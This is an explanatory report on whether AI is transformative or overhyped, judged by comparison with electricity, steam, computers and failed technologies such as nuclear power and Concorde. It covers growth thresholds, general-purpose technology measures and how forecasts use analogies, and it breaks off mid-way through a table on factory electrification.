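# Judging whether AI is transformative or overhyped by comparison with past technologies

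## What it means to call AI transformative or overhyped

People usually judge how far artificial intelligence (AI) will change the economy by comparing it with an older technology, such as steam power, the railways, electricity, the computer or the internet. Both sides of the argument use these comparisons, and can even cite the same technology: electricity remade every industry, but took decades to do so. "Transformative" and "overhyped" each cover several different claims, so both words need definitions before anyone can check either argument against figures.

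In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asked whether AI is normal, by which he meant a general-purpose technology that most of the economy comes to use, like electricity, the car and the internet. In May 2026, three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT, much of the visible evidence fitted that description. Gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year) was growing at an average pace, and unemployment was under 5 per cent. Employment and wages were still rising for radiologists, whose work had recently looked easy to automate.

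Thompson contrasted this with the expectation of many technologists that AI will learn to build better AI, which will in turn build better AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance of reaching that point by 2028. Thompson argued that a technology that improves itself would have no precedent, so the record of cars and power stations would be a poor guide. The figures of May 2026 count against the claim that AI had already transformed the economy, but they do little to settle whether it will, because growth would still look average until enough people used the technology.

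### From invention to productivity

"AI as Normal Technology", the 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that prompted Thompson's, separates several stages that the word "progress" lumps together. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, and innovation is turning those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises. In an example from a review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell, a company that trains a new language model has made an invention, and one that builds a legal research tool on the model has made a product innovation. Diffusion happens when law firms take up the tool en masse. A model's high exam score is therefore evidence about invention, but little evidence of how many law firms have changed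 the way they work.

Economists look for the results of diffusion in productivity. Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, rises when people find better ways of working, but also when they have more equipment. Economists try to isolate the effect of better ways of working with total factor productivity, whose growth is the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital (machines, buildings, software) does not explain.

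Suppose that in one year a country's output grows by 3 per cent, its hours worked by 1 per cent and its capital stock by 3 per cent, and that a third of national income goes to the owners of capital. The usual method weights each input's growth by its share of income. Capital then accounts for 1 point of the growth in output (a third of 3) and labour for about 0.7 (two thirds of 1). The remaining 1.3 points are growth in total factor productivity, while labour productivity, or output per hour, has grown by about 2 per cent. The difference matters for AI because data centres are capital. A country that builds many of them can raise its output per hour with little or no gain in total factor productivity.

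### Thresholds for "transformative"

The least demanding common standard for calling AI transformative is that it be a general-purpose technology. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, described these as technologies that many industries use, that have room to keep improving, and that make research in those industries more productive as they improve. Their examples were the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, used the same three criteria but conceded that most technologies meet each of them to some degree, so general-purpose technologies differ from others in degree. They found that electricity had spread more widely than information technology, but that information technology had improved faster and prompted more invention.

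A technology can be transformative in this sense without visibly changing the growth rate. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and growth, the more sceptical side agrees that AI will be transformative but points out that electricity, modern chemistry and the computer were too, and US growth stayed at around 2 per cent a year. A chart in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) shows US income per person staying close to a 2 per cent growth line since 1870, except during the Great Depression and the recovery during and after the Second World War. Growth might have slowed without the earlier technologies, so its steadiness does not prove that they did little. A writer can therefore call AI transformative in this sense and still expect no change in the trend.

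Holden Karnofsky set the bar much higher. Writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves a lot to judgement, he added a more detailed definition that AI could meet in any of these ways:

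- AI systems could do, unaided, all the work of human scientists in developing another technology that becomes the main driver of such a transition.
- AI systems could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or earned more than half of the world's wages.
- A technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could itself become the main driver of such a transition.

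The test about jobs and wages concerns what AI can do, so AI could pass it in a year when the growth figures had not changed. Karnofsky accepts that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other.

How big is a change on the scale of the industrial revolution? *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a comparison of such definitions, treats the answer as far from obvious. Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, approached it by charting six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than the effect of the Black Death or the two world wars. It was also much larger than that of the "second" and "third" industrial revolutions, the names that historians often give to the eras of electricity and computing. On this reading, someone who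 predicts that AI will matter as much as electricity is predicting that it will *not* be transformative. Muehlhauser found that most people who met the definition misunderstood it, and took it for something much smaller. (One could object that electricity was part of what made the long change after 1800 so large, in which case the two are hard to pull apart.)

A numerical threshold avoids some of this trouble. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defined explosive growth as growth of more than 30 per cent a year in gross world product, the output of all countries together, and judged it plausible by 2100 but far from certain. His colleague Ajeya Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that drives world output to grow by roughly 20 to 30 per cent a year. The same phrase has therefore had two different thresholds at the same foundation.

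Doubling times show how far apart these growth rates are. A quantity that grows at a steady yearly rate *g* doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*) years.

| Growth per year | Where the rate comes from | Doubling time | Size after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | US income per person since 1870 | 35 years | 1.2 times |
| 3% | World output since 1900 | 23 years | 1.3 times |
| 30% | Davidson's explosive growth | 2.6 years | 13.8 times |

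The 3 per cent figure comes from Davidson's shorter summary, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021). That figure is for total output, which also rises with population, while the 2 per cent figure is per person.

Growth during the industrial revolution was far below the explosive rate. The economist Tyler Cowen puts typical growth in that period at about 1.5 per cent a year, which means a doubling every 47 years or so. The total change was enormous because that growth continued. A forecast of change "on the scale of the industrial revolution" therefore specifies the size of the change but not its speed. That may be why the *ETAI White Paper* (2024), in restating Karnofsky's definition, adds that the transition would take much less time.

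Some economists use "transformative AI" as a starting assumption. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, asked contributors to a 2025 conference to assume AI on the level of a "country of geniuses in a data center" and work out what would follow, including the growth rate. One contributor, Ben Jones, argues that even unlimited machine intelligence would have to wait for physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption. Looser usage is also common. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, counts steam, electricity and computers among the "transformative innovations", so his bar is at about the level of a general-purpose technology.

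### What "overhyped" can mean

People who call AI overhyped may be disputing claims about what it can do, when its effects arrive, how large they are, or who makes money from them.

On ability, Thompson quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who said that AI still "cannot operate without supervision" and that it could not do any job that existed in 2022 from end to end, not even a translator's. This is a demanding test, because a system that does most of a translator's work under supervision fails it but could still halve the price of a translation. Claims about ability also go out of date quickly, because a single new model can disprove them.

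AI may do everything its makers promise and still disappoint people who expected results within a year or two. Narayanan and Kapoor expect its economic effects to unfold over decades. A new technology often needs complementary investment, meaning spending on reorganisation, training, buildings and software, before it brings economic gains. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam power, in use in Britain from the late eighteenth century, brought its gains only after 1830 because the industries that first used it were a small part of the economy. Kishtainy thinks AI's effects may come faster than steam's did, if computing is a guide. Someone who calls AI overhyped in this sense thinks its effects will take longer than enthusiasts expect, but may agree with them about everything else.

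Estimates of AI's economic benefit differ enormously. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, contrast the economist Daron Acemoglu's view that AI will add less than 2 per cent to US GDP over ten years with the view that world output could grow by more than 30 per cent a year. Acemoglu's figure comes to less than 0.2 percentage points a year, while ten years of growth at 30 per cent would multiply output nearly fourteen times. Because his estimate covers only ten years, the low figure might mean that the benefits are small or that they will come later. Only a longer forecast could distinguish the two.

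In *The AI Boom Has Entered Its 'Wait, Is This Worth It?' Era*, also from May 2026, Thompson recalls that from late 2022 to 2025 the largest cloud-computing companies put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI infrastructure while AI revenue lagged behind. He saw a strong case then that supply was outrunning demand, as in other industrial bubbles. He says a new phase began at the end of 2025 with the arrival of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks for a user). Losses for investors would not show that the technology had failed. If many firms build the same thing and compete on price, customers keep most of the benefit and shareholders may never recover their money. Conversely, a firm with no serious rivals can earn a great deal from a product that adds little to the economy as a whole.

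### One forecast under two thresholds

In 2024 Cowen told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI would raise annual economic growth by about half a percentage point. He said this "will transform the entire world" over thirty or forty years, though people would hardly notice it in any given year. In *Why I think AI take off is relatively slow* he calls the number "very much a guess".

Suppose Cowen is right and growth rises from 2 to 2.5 per cent a year. The economy then doubles every 28 years instead of every 35. It is 16 per cent larger after thirty years than it would have been without AI, and 22 per cent larger after forty. Davidson could accept all these figures and would still call them the "standard story", a label he extends to growth of as much as 4 per cent a year. By Cotra's definition, a century of such growth would mean that transformative AI had not arrived. Cowen and Davidson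 would agree about the economy and differ only in their thresholds. A gain of 22 per cent over forty years is a lot of money, but it seems a little small to justify Cowen's phrase unless one also counts changes that GDP measures poorly, such as a drug reaching patients ten years earlier.

People who agree on a threshold can still disagree about AI's future. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write with three contributors to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes human ability within a few years. All five expect AI to be at least as big a deal as the internet, and agree that it will remain a normal technology until it can do virtually everything people do, as well as the best of them. They disagree about what happens when AI automates AI research. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically, while Narayanan and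 Kapoor expect a shortage of real-world data and other outside limits to hold it back. Both sides say they want measurements that could distinguish the two futures early.

Any such measurement needs a standard of what is normal, so this report first covers the choice of past technologies, then the histories of electricity and computers, which writers on AI cite most. Next it covers how fast AI spreads, which bears on whether its effects will come late, and the productivity figures, which bear on whether those effects are small. It then examines whether AI's progress is compounding, to test Thompson's exception, and growth across the whole economy, to test Davidson's threshold. Missed promises and investment booms come last because they bear on what AI can do and on whether its investors will get their money back.

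## Choosing past technologies to compare with AI

Most writers who compare AI with older technologies class it as a general-purpose technology, along with steam, electricity and the computer. Zeytoon-Nejad does so and suggests that AI can follow electricity, whose largest benefits came from the industries that used power rather than the industry that sold it. Kishtainy says only that AI may belong in the group. Whether it does is partly a matter of measurement. Economists have measured all three of Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's marks of a general-purpose technology (breadth of use, improvement, and invention in other industries), but the results have been hard to reconcile with the label even for electricity.

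### Putting numbers on the three marks

Jovanovic and Rousseau measured how widely each technology was used across industries. For electricity, they calculated the share of horsepower that came from electric motors in each of fifteen branches of US manufacturing. For information technology, they calculated the share of capital made up of computers and software in each of 62 industries. They date the start of an era to the year the technology reached a 1 per cent share in the median industry, which was 1894 for electricity and 1971 for information technology. Using the median excludes technologies that spread through only one industry. If only printing had adopted electricity, for example, the median share would have stayed at zero.

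Jovanovic and Rousseau measured improvement by price, reasoning that a better technology delivers the same quality for less money. Relative to consumer prices in general, electricity and motor vehicles both became about ten times cheaper during the twentieth century, while computers became about 10,000 times cheaper between 1960 and the end of the century. They admit that this comparison somewhat understates electricity's improvement, because the price of a kilowatt-hour doesn't reflect improvements in the motors and appliances that run on it.

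Invention in other industries is the hardest mark to measure, and probably the one that matters most for growth. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb describe a feedback loop in which innovation by the people who make a technology encourages innovation by the people who use it, and vice versa. That loop could keep productivity growing for a long time. Jovanovic and Rousseau counted US patents per person and found surges between 1900 and 1930 and again after 1977, which roughly match their two eras. Because a change in patent law can also cause a surge, they checked trademarks, which come under different rules, and found much the same pattern. Even so, a national count does not show whether the inventors used electricity.

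Patent citations get closer to that. A patent lists the earlier patents it builds on, so if later patents from many different fields cite an invention, it was probably useful in many fields. Hall and Trajtenberg (2004), in *Uncovering GPTS with Patent Data*, applied this idea to three million US patents from 1967 to 1999. Their measures included the number of citations, the growth of the patent's class, and a score for "generality". The usual formula for that score is

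G = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

where each *s* is the share of a patent's citations that comes from one field. If every citation comes from the same field, G is 0. If five fields supply a fifth each, G is 1 − 5 × 0.2², or 0.8.

### Does electricity qualify?

Moser and Nicholas (2004), in *Was electricity a general purpose technology?*, applied measures of this kind to 1920s patents held by publicly traded companies and rejected the hypothesis that electricity was a general-purpose technology. Since electricity is the example nearly everyone gives first, the result casts doubt either on its status as a general-purpose technology or on the test.

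*Unravelling the Trail of a GPT* (Petralia, 2017) compares the electricity result with two others. Hall and Trajtenberg's indicators did not give information technology the profile that theory predicts either. Feldman and Yoon, who also used patents, found that a gene-splicing method did look like a general-purpose technology. If tests of this type don't identify electricity as a general-purpose technology but do identify gene splicing as one, they are probably measuring something other than economic importance.

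Petralia distrusts citations as a measure of older inventions. Computerised US patent records began only in 1975, so researchers have studied earlier inventions through the much later patents that cite them. An electrical invention from 1925 that every engineer knew by 1940 might get few citations in 1980 because it had spread so widely. Petralia instead used the technical classes of patents from the period. Electrical and electronic inventions grew from about 1 per cent of US patents in 1850 to nearly 10 per cent in 1930, and on his indicators electricity meets all three criteria. Between 1860 and 1930, counties where electrical invention spread also saw gains in income per person and wages, after he allowed for factors such as mineral deposits and the number of post offices (a rough guide to the presence of the state). But inventors may have preferred to live in places that were getting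 richer anyway.

Other economists have used production figures instead of patents. *In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology* (2007) reports a clear effect of electrification on energy productivity, meaning output per unit of energy, in the broad branches of Swedish industry that used electricity in several ways. *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* (Ristuccia and Solomou, 2014) compares manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan in the early twentieth century. It finds no general productivity boost from the spread of electric power, and gains that varied widely between countries.

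This last result is a bigger problem than the patent dispute for anyone who wants to predict AI's future from electricity's past. Writers who say "electricity" usually mean electricity in American factories. The same motors were on sale in all five countries but the benefits differed, so factors other than the technology must have caused much of the difference.

### Tests on AI

*GPTs Are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou of OpenAI and three co-authors, is the best-known attempt to apply the three marks to current AI. It uses a US government database of the tasks that make up each occupation. Human raters and GPT-4 each judged whether a large language model could at least halve the time a task takes without loss of quality. The paper counts tasks that meet this test as "exposed". By this measure, about 80 per cent of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19 per cent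 had at least half.

These figures mainly measure how widely AI could be used, rather than how widely it is used. In 1890, engineers asked which factory machines an electric motor could turn would have correctly said nearly all of them, but that answer would have been a very poor forecast of actual use in 1900. The ratings also describe 2023 models, so they may well understate what current systems can do.

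*Could Machine Learning Be a General Purpose Technology?* (2023), by Avi Goldfarb, Bledi Taska and Florenta Teodoridis, uses online job advertisements to compare emerging technologies. It assumes that if a technology is becoming general-purpose, employers in many industries will be hiring people who know it, including for research. Machine learning and related data-science skills came out as relatively likely to qualify. Job advertisements are firmer evidence than a rating of what is possible, because employers who advertise a post intend to spend money on it. Another strength is that the study compares machine learning with technologies whose success was not yet known. However, the data mostly reflect the machine learning that firms used before ChatGPT, such as prediction and recommendation systems.

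Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) asked how generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) might affect productivity. They use the light bulb as an example of an invention whose effect on growth wears off. Output per hour grows faster while people are installing light bulbs. Once everyone has them, it stays at its higher level but grows no faster than before. A 10 per cent gain spread over ten years, for instance, adds about 1 percentage point a year to growth during that decade and nothing afterwards. They argue that the effect on growth lasts longer for general-purpose technologies and for inventions that make research itself more efficient, as the microscope did. They see signs that generative AI is both. The evidence so far is suggestive at best, since much of it concerns new products and early uses rather than measured output.

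### Is the category any use?

The economic historian Alexander Field doubts that "general-purpose technology" is a useful category. The cotton gin had large effects on productivity despite having a single purpose, while the felt-tipped pen has many purposes and hardly any effect. If generality is such a poor guide to importance, then showing that AI is general is weak evidence of how much it will matter.

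Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, reply with a longer definition. A general-purpose technology starts crude, develops together with a cluster of supporting technologies, makes many further inventions possible, and eventually changes economic and often social and political arrangements. It also has a wide range of applications and no close substitutes. The last condition rules out the felt-tipped pen, because a ballpoint or a pencil will do. They agree that a technology, such as the cotton gin, can be important without being general-purpose. They also accept that the boundary is blurred, but point out that economists find the concepts of monopoly and oligopoly useful even though no exact number of firms separates the two.

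This seems a fair defence of the concept for people who build theories of growth. It is less helpful to forecasters, because Bekar and colleagues save the concept partly by giving up its predictions. They define a general-purpose technology by its technical characteristics and treat any effect on productivity as a possible consequence. They say that only the early theories implied that such a technology must bring a slowdown and then a surge, and that economists designed those theories to produce that pattern. So showing that AI is a general-purpose technology does not establish how it will affect growth or whether its effects will be delayed.

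It can also be hard to say when a technology becomes general-purpose. Bekar and colleagues say that the electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, with no obvious moment in between when it became one. Some technologies with the potential to become general-purpose never do. They give the example of the hydrogen fuel cell, which had many of the right characteristics, but engineers could not make it efficient enough for wide use.

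### The technologies missing from the list

People usually compare AI with electricity, steam and computers because those technologies succeeded. People in earlier decades expected other technologies to be transformative too, and a forecaster who leaves out the ones that failed will overrate the chances of any new technology that resembles the successful ones.

Nuclear power is the clearest case. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would have electricity at home "too cheap to meter". By the early 1970s the commission expected the United States to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000. There turned out to be roughly 100, which supplied about a fifth of the country's electricity. That is a large industry, but it did not make electricity nearly free, and most people's lives would be much the same if the electricity had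 come from coal.

Supersonic travel fell much further short of expectations. In the 1960s many in aviation expected supersonic airliners to take over long-distance passenger routes, and Boeing designed its 747 to carry freight as well, partly because it thought passengers would soon prefer something faster. Airlines took out options on dozens of Concordes, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France were building. Only fourteen entered commercial service, all with British Airways and Air France, and the last retired in 2003.

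Bekar and colleagues' condition that a technology has no close substitutes partly explains both cases. Coal and gas plants produced identical electricity, and an ordinary jet reached the same airport a few hours later for a fraction of the fare. 3D printing has a similar difficulty in mass production, where moulding is usually cheaper. Perhaps so does the metaverse, the shared virtual world after which Facebook renamed its parent company in 2021, since people can already meet by video call. Mark Zuckerberg hoped it would reach a billion people within a decade, and that decade has not yet ended. For AI, the obvious substitutes are human workers and ordinary software. How close they are depends on the task, the price, and how often the AI makes mistakes.

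Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, is a more uncomfortable example because it did well on the formal tests. Its patents score significantly higher on generality than those for information technology. It has found real uses in materials and coatings, but few people would now rank it with the computer. A technology can evidently score high on generality early on and still end up with a fairly narrow range of uses.

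Leaving out the failures particularly weakens the popular argument that AI's disappointments are no cause for concern because electricity disappointed people at first too. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that people hailed forty technologies as the next great one, and four of them were. All four disappointed at first, and so did thirty of the thirty-six failures. Of the thirty-four that disappointed early, about 12 per cent became great, compared with 10 per cent of all forty. Early disappointment is thus almost worthless as evidence in either direction, because it is common among both successes and failures.

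Sceptics can make the same mistake if they pick their examples after the outcomes are known and list only technologies that disappointed, such as the metaverse, 3D printing and Concorde.

### How to test an analogy

The philosopher of science Mary Hesse, in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), recommended listing the features of two cases in parallel columns and sorting them into similarities, differences, and points where nobody yet knows. For the similarities to support a prediction about the less familiar case, they must have helped cause the outcome in the familiar one. Earth and Mars both have two polar ice caps and a day of about twenty-four hours, but neither fact is why Earth has life, so neither is much of a reason to expect life on Mars.

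Paul Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010) turned this into a procedure. The person making the argument first states exactly how the features of the familiar case led to the outcome. They then ask whether the same connection could hold in the new case, looking for differences that would break it and ignoring any others, however striking.

Arguments about AI often skip the question of whether a difference between two technologies affects the comparison. An essay in City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute (a free-market think tank), rejects the comparison with railways because AI is not a transport technology, and calls the comparison with electricity a category error because power stations produce energy while AI uses it. Both differences are real. But people generally bring up the railways because investors built too much track too early, and investors could do the same with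 data centres. The difference between AI and transport would matter here only if something about transport had caused the overbuilding.

The same essay offers artificial light as a better parallel, because electric lighting led to cinema and eventually the laser. It calls the chemical industry the best parallel, because chemists combine elements by rules to make new products for every sector. Baily and colleagues also use electric light, but as an example of an invention whose effect on growth fades. The two uses don't conflict, because the essay refers to the further inventions that lighting made possible, while Baily and colleagues refer to its direct effect on output per hour. Comparing AI to the light bulb therefore means little unless the writer specifies which effect they have in mind.

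A more serious argument is that electricity produced its big gains late because factories had to change around it, so AI will too. This argument includes an explicit causal explanation for electricity's delay, which historians broadly accept. Many early factories replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old system of shafts, and the big gains came only after they adopted new machinery and layouts.

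| Feature | Electricity in factories | AI in office work | Does it affect the delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Nearly all manufacturing | Much desk work | Not by itself |
| Delivery | New wiring, motors and power stations | Mostly existing computers and networks, plus new data centres | Yes; suggests a shorter delay |
| What has to change around it | Machinery, buildings, floor plans | Software, procedures, who checks the work and who is liable for it | Yes; suggests some delay |
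| Life of the old arrangement | Decades, for a sound building | Anything from weeks to decades | Yes; direction unclear |
| Help from the technology itself | A motor cannot redesign a factory | AI can write some of the software that firms need | Yes; suggests a shorter delay |

Eloundou and her co-authors have some evidence that AI needs an equivalent rebuilding. They estimated that workers could do about 15 per cent of all tasks in the US economy much faster with a language model alone, and between 47 and 56 per cent with further software built on top of the model. On these estimates, roughly 70 per cent of the tasks that AI could speed up depend on somebody building tools around the model, and then on firms fitting those tools into their work. A company that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is in much the same position as a mill owner who replaced the steam engine with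 one large motor.

The analogy with electricity therefore supports the prediction that most of AI's gains will come after firms reorganise their work. It gives much weaker support to the claim that this will take decades, because electricity's delay came partly from factors such as the cost of wiring and the long life of buildings, which apply only partly to AI. Anyone predicting a forty-year delay for AI as well would need to identify what will hold it back that long, such as professional licensing or liability law, and argue for that directly. The analogy also implies a testable prediction that firms that reorganise their work around AI should gain noticeably more than firms that only buy access to it.

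### Language as a closer parallel than steam

Some writers think AI should not be compared with engines at all. In *Closer to Language than Steam*, Fang, Tao and Li (2025) argue that AI's true predecessors are written language and the printing press, because AI extends thought, whereas steam extended human muscle. Writing let people store knowledge outside their heads and pass it on across centuries, and printing made copies cheap. They think AI goes further because it can also analyse stored knowledge and produce new material from it.

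They put this into a small model. The productivity of mental work, P, depends on human cognitive capacity C, accessible knowledge K and effort E:

P = A × C^α × K^β × E^γ

with exponents that add up to 1 (A is a constant that stands for things like the quality of institutions). Writing and printing raise K. AI multiplies C and E. If AI multiplies them by η_C and η_E, productivity rises by a factor of η_C^α × η_E^γ, and Fang and colleagues speak of a productivity revolution when this factor passes some threshold τ.

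As a made-up example, suppose each exponent is one third. An invention that doubles accessible knowledge, like the printing press, then raises productivity by 26 per cent, while AI that doubles both capacity and effort raises it by 59 per cent. AI has the larger effect only because the model lets it increase two of the three inputs, and the size of the effect depends entirely on multipliers that would have to be measured. Someone must also choose τ before the condition for a revolution has a numerical value. The equations therefore make the proposal more precise but add no evidence for it.

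Hesse's question is more revealing. AI systems do resemble writing in that they work with words and are useful in almost any occupation that involves knowledge. This partly explains why writing changed the economy, but writing also needed readers, and for most of its history few people could read. If AI follows the same pattern, its economic benefits will come very slowly and depend on mass education. Fang and colleagues instead expect AI to spread far faster than writing did because it travels over the internet, and they give the example of ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months. They may well be right, but their argument relies on a difference between AI and writing, so the analogy doesn't support it. The analogy also can't provide a growth rate, because there are no productivity statistics for ancient Mesopotamia.

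The proposal does suggest where to look for AI's effects. If AI resembles writing more than steam power, its main effects might appear in how quickly people make and share discoveries, and factory-style measures of output per hour would show them late.

### Do analogies improve forecasts?

Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong tested this in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2007). They gave experts disguised descriptions of eight real conflicts, including disputes over pay and a hostile takeover bid, and asked them to pick from a short list the decision the parties eventually made in each. Some experts used unaided judgement. Others thought of as many similar conflicts as they could, rated how similar each one was, and noted which option on the list best matched how it ended. An administrator then turned these answers into a forecast.

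| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 28% |
| Experts, unaided | 32% |
| Experts with structured analogies | 46% |
| The same, for experts with two or more analogies and direct experience of the closest one | 60% |

Experts who forecast without the procedure barely beat chance, which gives some reason to doubt predictions about technology that rest on general expertise. The procedure made forecasts considerably more accurate, especially when an expert could think of more than one similar case. This suggests that the method is weakest when a writer compares AI only with electricity. Letting the experts collaborate made no difference to accuracy.

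These results do not easily apply to AI. The conflicts ended fairly quickly and had a handful of clear outcomes, whereas AI's effect on the economy will take years to emerge and could fall anywhere on a scale. Nobody alive has direct experience of running a factory during electrification, so there is no counterpart to the group that reached 60 per cent. The experts would also mostly name the same three or four technologies, and ten people who all name electricity provide only one case.

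Even so, parts of the procedure would be easy to borrow. A panel could define the possible outcomes in advance (for example, US labour productivity growth over the next ten years of below 1.5 per cent, between 1.5 and 2.5 per cent, or above 2.5 per cent) and have people rate how similar each past technology is to AI before anyone looks up what happened to productivity. This would at least stop them from picking whichever analogy supports the answer they already prefer.

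### Why people cannot agree on the reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster uses to predict a new one. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky recommended this approach, later known as the "outside view", to counter over-optimism. For example, a forecaster would estimate how late a building project will finish by looking up how late similar projects finished, rather than by thinking through the project's details. This works well for building projects because there are thousands of them and people broadly agree on which ones are similar.

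With AI neither condition holds. Each of the following classes has a reasonable claim to include it.

| Reference class | Members | What it suggests for AI |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | Steam, electricity, computers | Large effects, probably after a delay |
| Technologies that people promoted as revolutionary | All of the above, plus nuclear power, supersonic travel, the metaverse | Most likely a narrower role than promised |
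| Tools for handling knowledge | Writing, printing | Deep effects on learning and discovery, at an unknown speed |
| Inventions that make research cheaper | The microscope | A longer-lasting rise in growth |

Even people who choose the same class of technologies can disagree about which ones belong in it. Bekar and colleagues describe a split between scholars who recognise only two or three general-purpose technologies since the industrial revolution and others who accept many more. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg thought there were a handful in every period. If a class has only three members, adding or dropping one can change the average a lot. Because the outcomes take decades, nobody can build up a track record that shows whose choice of class predicts best.

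In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the term "outside view" has made matters worse because people had begun to use it for many things besides reference classes, including extending a trend line, deferring to experts, averaging several models, and distrusting any conclusion that sounds strange. There is decent evidence that forecasters do better when they start from a well-chosen reference class, but much less for some of the other habits, which gain credibility from sharing the name. He advised people to stop using the phrase and say which method they mean.

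Someone who says that, on the outside view, AI will be like electricity might mean several different things. They might mean that general-purpose technologies took decades on average to deliver their benefits, which can be checked by asking which technologies they are counting and what dates they are using. They might mean that forecasts of sudden change usually fail, which can be checked against a record of such forecasts, including the successful ones. Or they might just find the alternative hard to believe.

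People still disagree about whether self-improving AI would have a precedent. Thompson argued that it would not. If so, its reference class has no past members. Others reply that computers have long helped engineers design better computers, as Bekar and colleagues note, but that growth stayed ordinary. Past technologies can't show whether AI's contribution to its own development differs from this in kind or only in amount, so answering that question requires looking at present-day AI research.

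## Electricity in factories: why the gains took decades

People who cite electricity's slow start usually mean American manufacturing between about 1880 and 1930. Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) reconstructed how factories changed, using the lectures and trade journals of the engineers who electrified them. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, then made the episode famous by using it to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity.

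### From the steam engine to the single-storey plant

In a typical factory of the early 1880s, one steam engine or water wheel drove every machine. It turned line shafts, metal rods that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the power upstairs through holes in the ceilings. Other belts ran from the line shafts to shorter shafts, and from those down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the line shafts.

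The whole network of shafts turned from morning to night, however few machines were in use. Engineers estimated that turning the shafts alone took anywhere from about a third to three-quarters of the engine's output. If a line shaft broke, a whole room stopped work. Probably the biggest drawback, which few owners noticed, was that machines had to be placed to suit the shafts rather than the order of the work, so workers carried half-finished goods back and forth.

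Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electric motors in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling electric power. At first, a motor replaced a factory's engine and turned the same shafts. A professor who visited the Ponemah textile mill in Connecticut in 1895 found the motors in the basement, near the engines they had replaced. One of them drove 1,200 looms, with power from a dam upriver.

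This made sense at the time, though it looks half-hearted in hindsight. Large mills could use cheap water power from some distance away, and small workshops could stop running small steam engines, which wasted a lot of coal. In *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, Devine cites figures of 7 to 10 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour for a small engine, compared with as little as 1.5 pounds for a large one.

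The next arrangement was group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. An early example was General Electric's plant at Schenectady, New York, where 43 motors turned about a mile of shafting in perhaps forty separate shops. Managers could now stop one shop while the others kept running, and architects could put workshops in wings that a line shaft could hardly have reached. Group drive typically saved 20 to 25 per cent of the coal. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of a finished product, so saving even a quarter of it cut total costs by less than 1 per cent.

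Unit drive, with a motor on every machine, eliminated the shafting. Most engineers in the 1890s advised against it for all but the largest machines. A shared motor only had to cover the average load of its group, while an individual motor had to handle its machine's heaviest load, so unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity. Unit drive paid for itself because it changed how the factory worked. Owners could arrange machines in the order of the work and move them without disturbing the rest. Cranes could travel overhead where the belts had been. The rooms were cleaner and better lit, and operators could hold a machine at a steady speed.

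In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarized manufacturers' reports that electric drive often raised output by 20 to 30 per cent or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times the power of shafts and belts.

Unit drive also made it worth designing a different kind of building. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) describes single-storey plants in which materials moved in a line from machine to machine. The walls could be lighter because they no longer had to support heavy shafting. Managers could rearrange one department without shutting down the whole plant. Henry Ford's moving assembly line, which spread widely in the 1920s, suited a factory much better when power came through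 wires instead of shafts.

### When productivity rose

Devine gives each source's share of the power used to drive machinery, along with the economist John Kendrick's estimates of manufacturing output per hour. The last column is calculated from Kendrick's estimates.

| Year | Electric motors | Steam | Output per hour (1879 = 100) | Yearly growth over the previous ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
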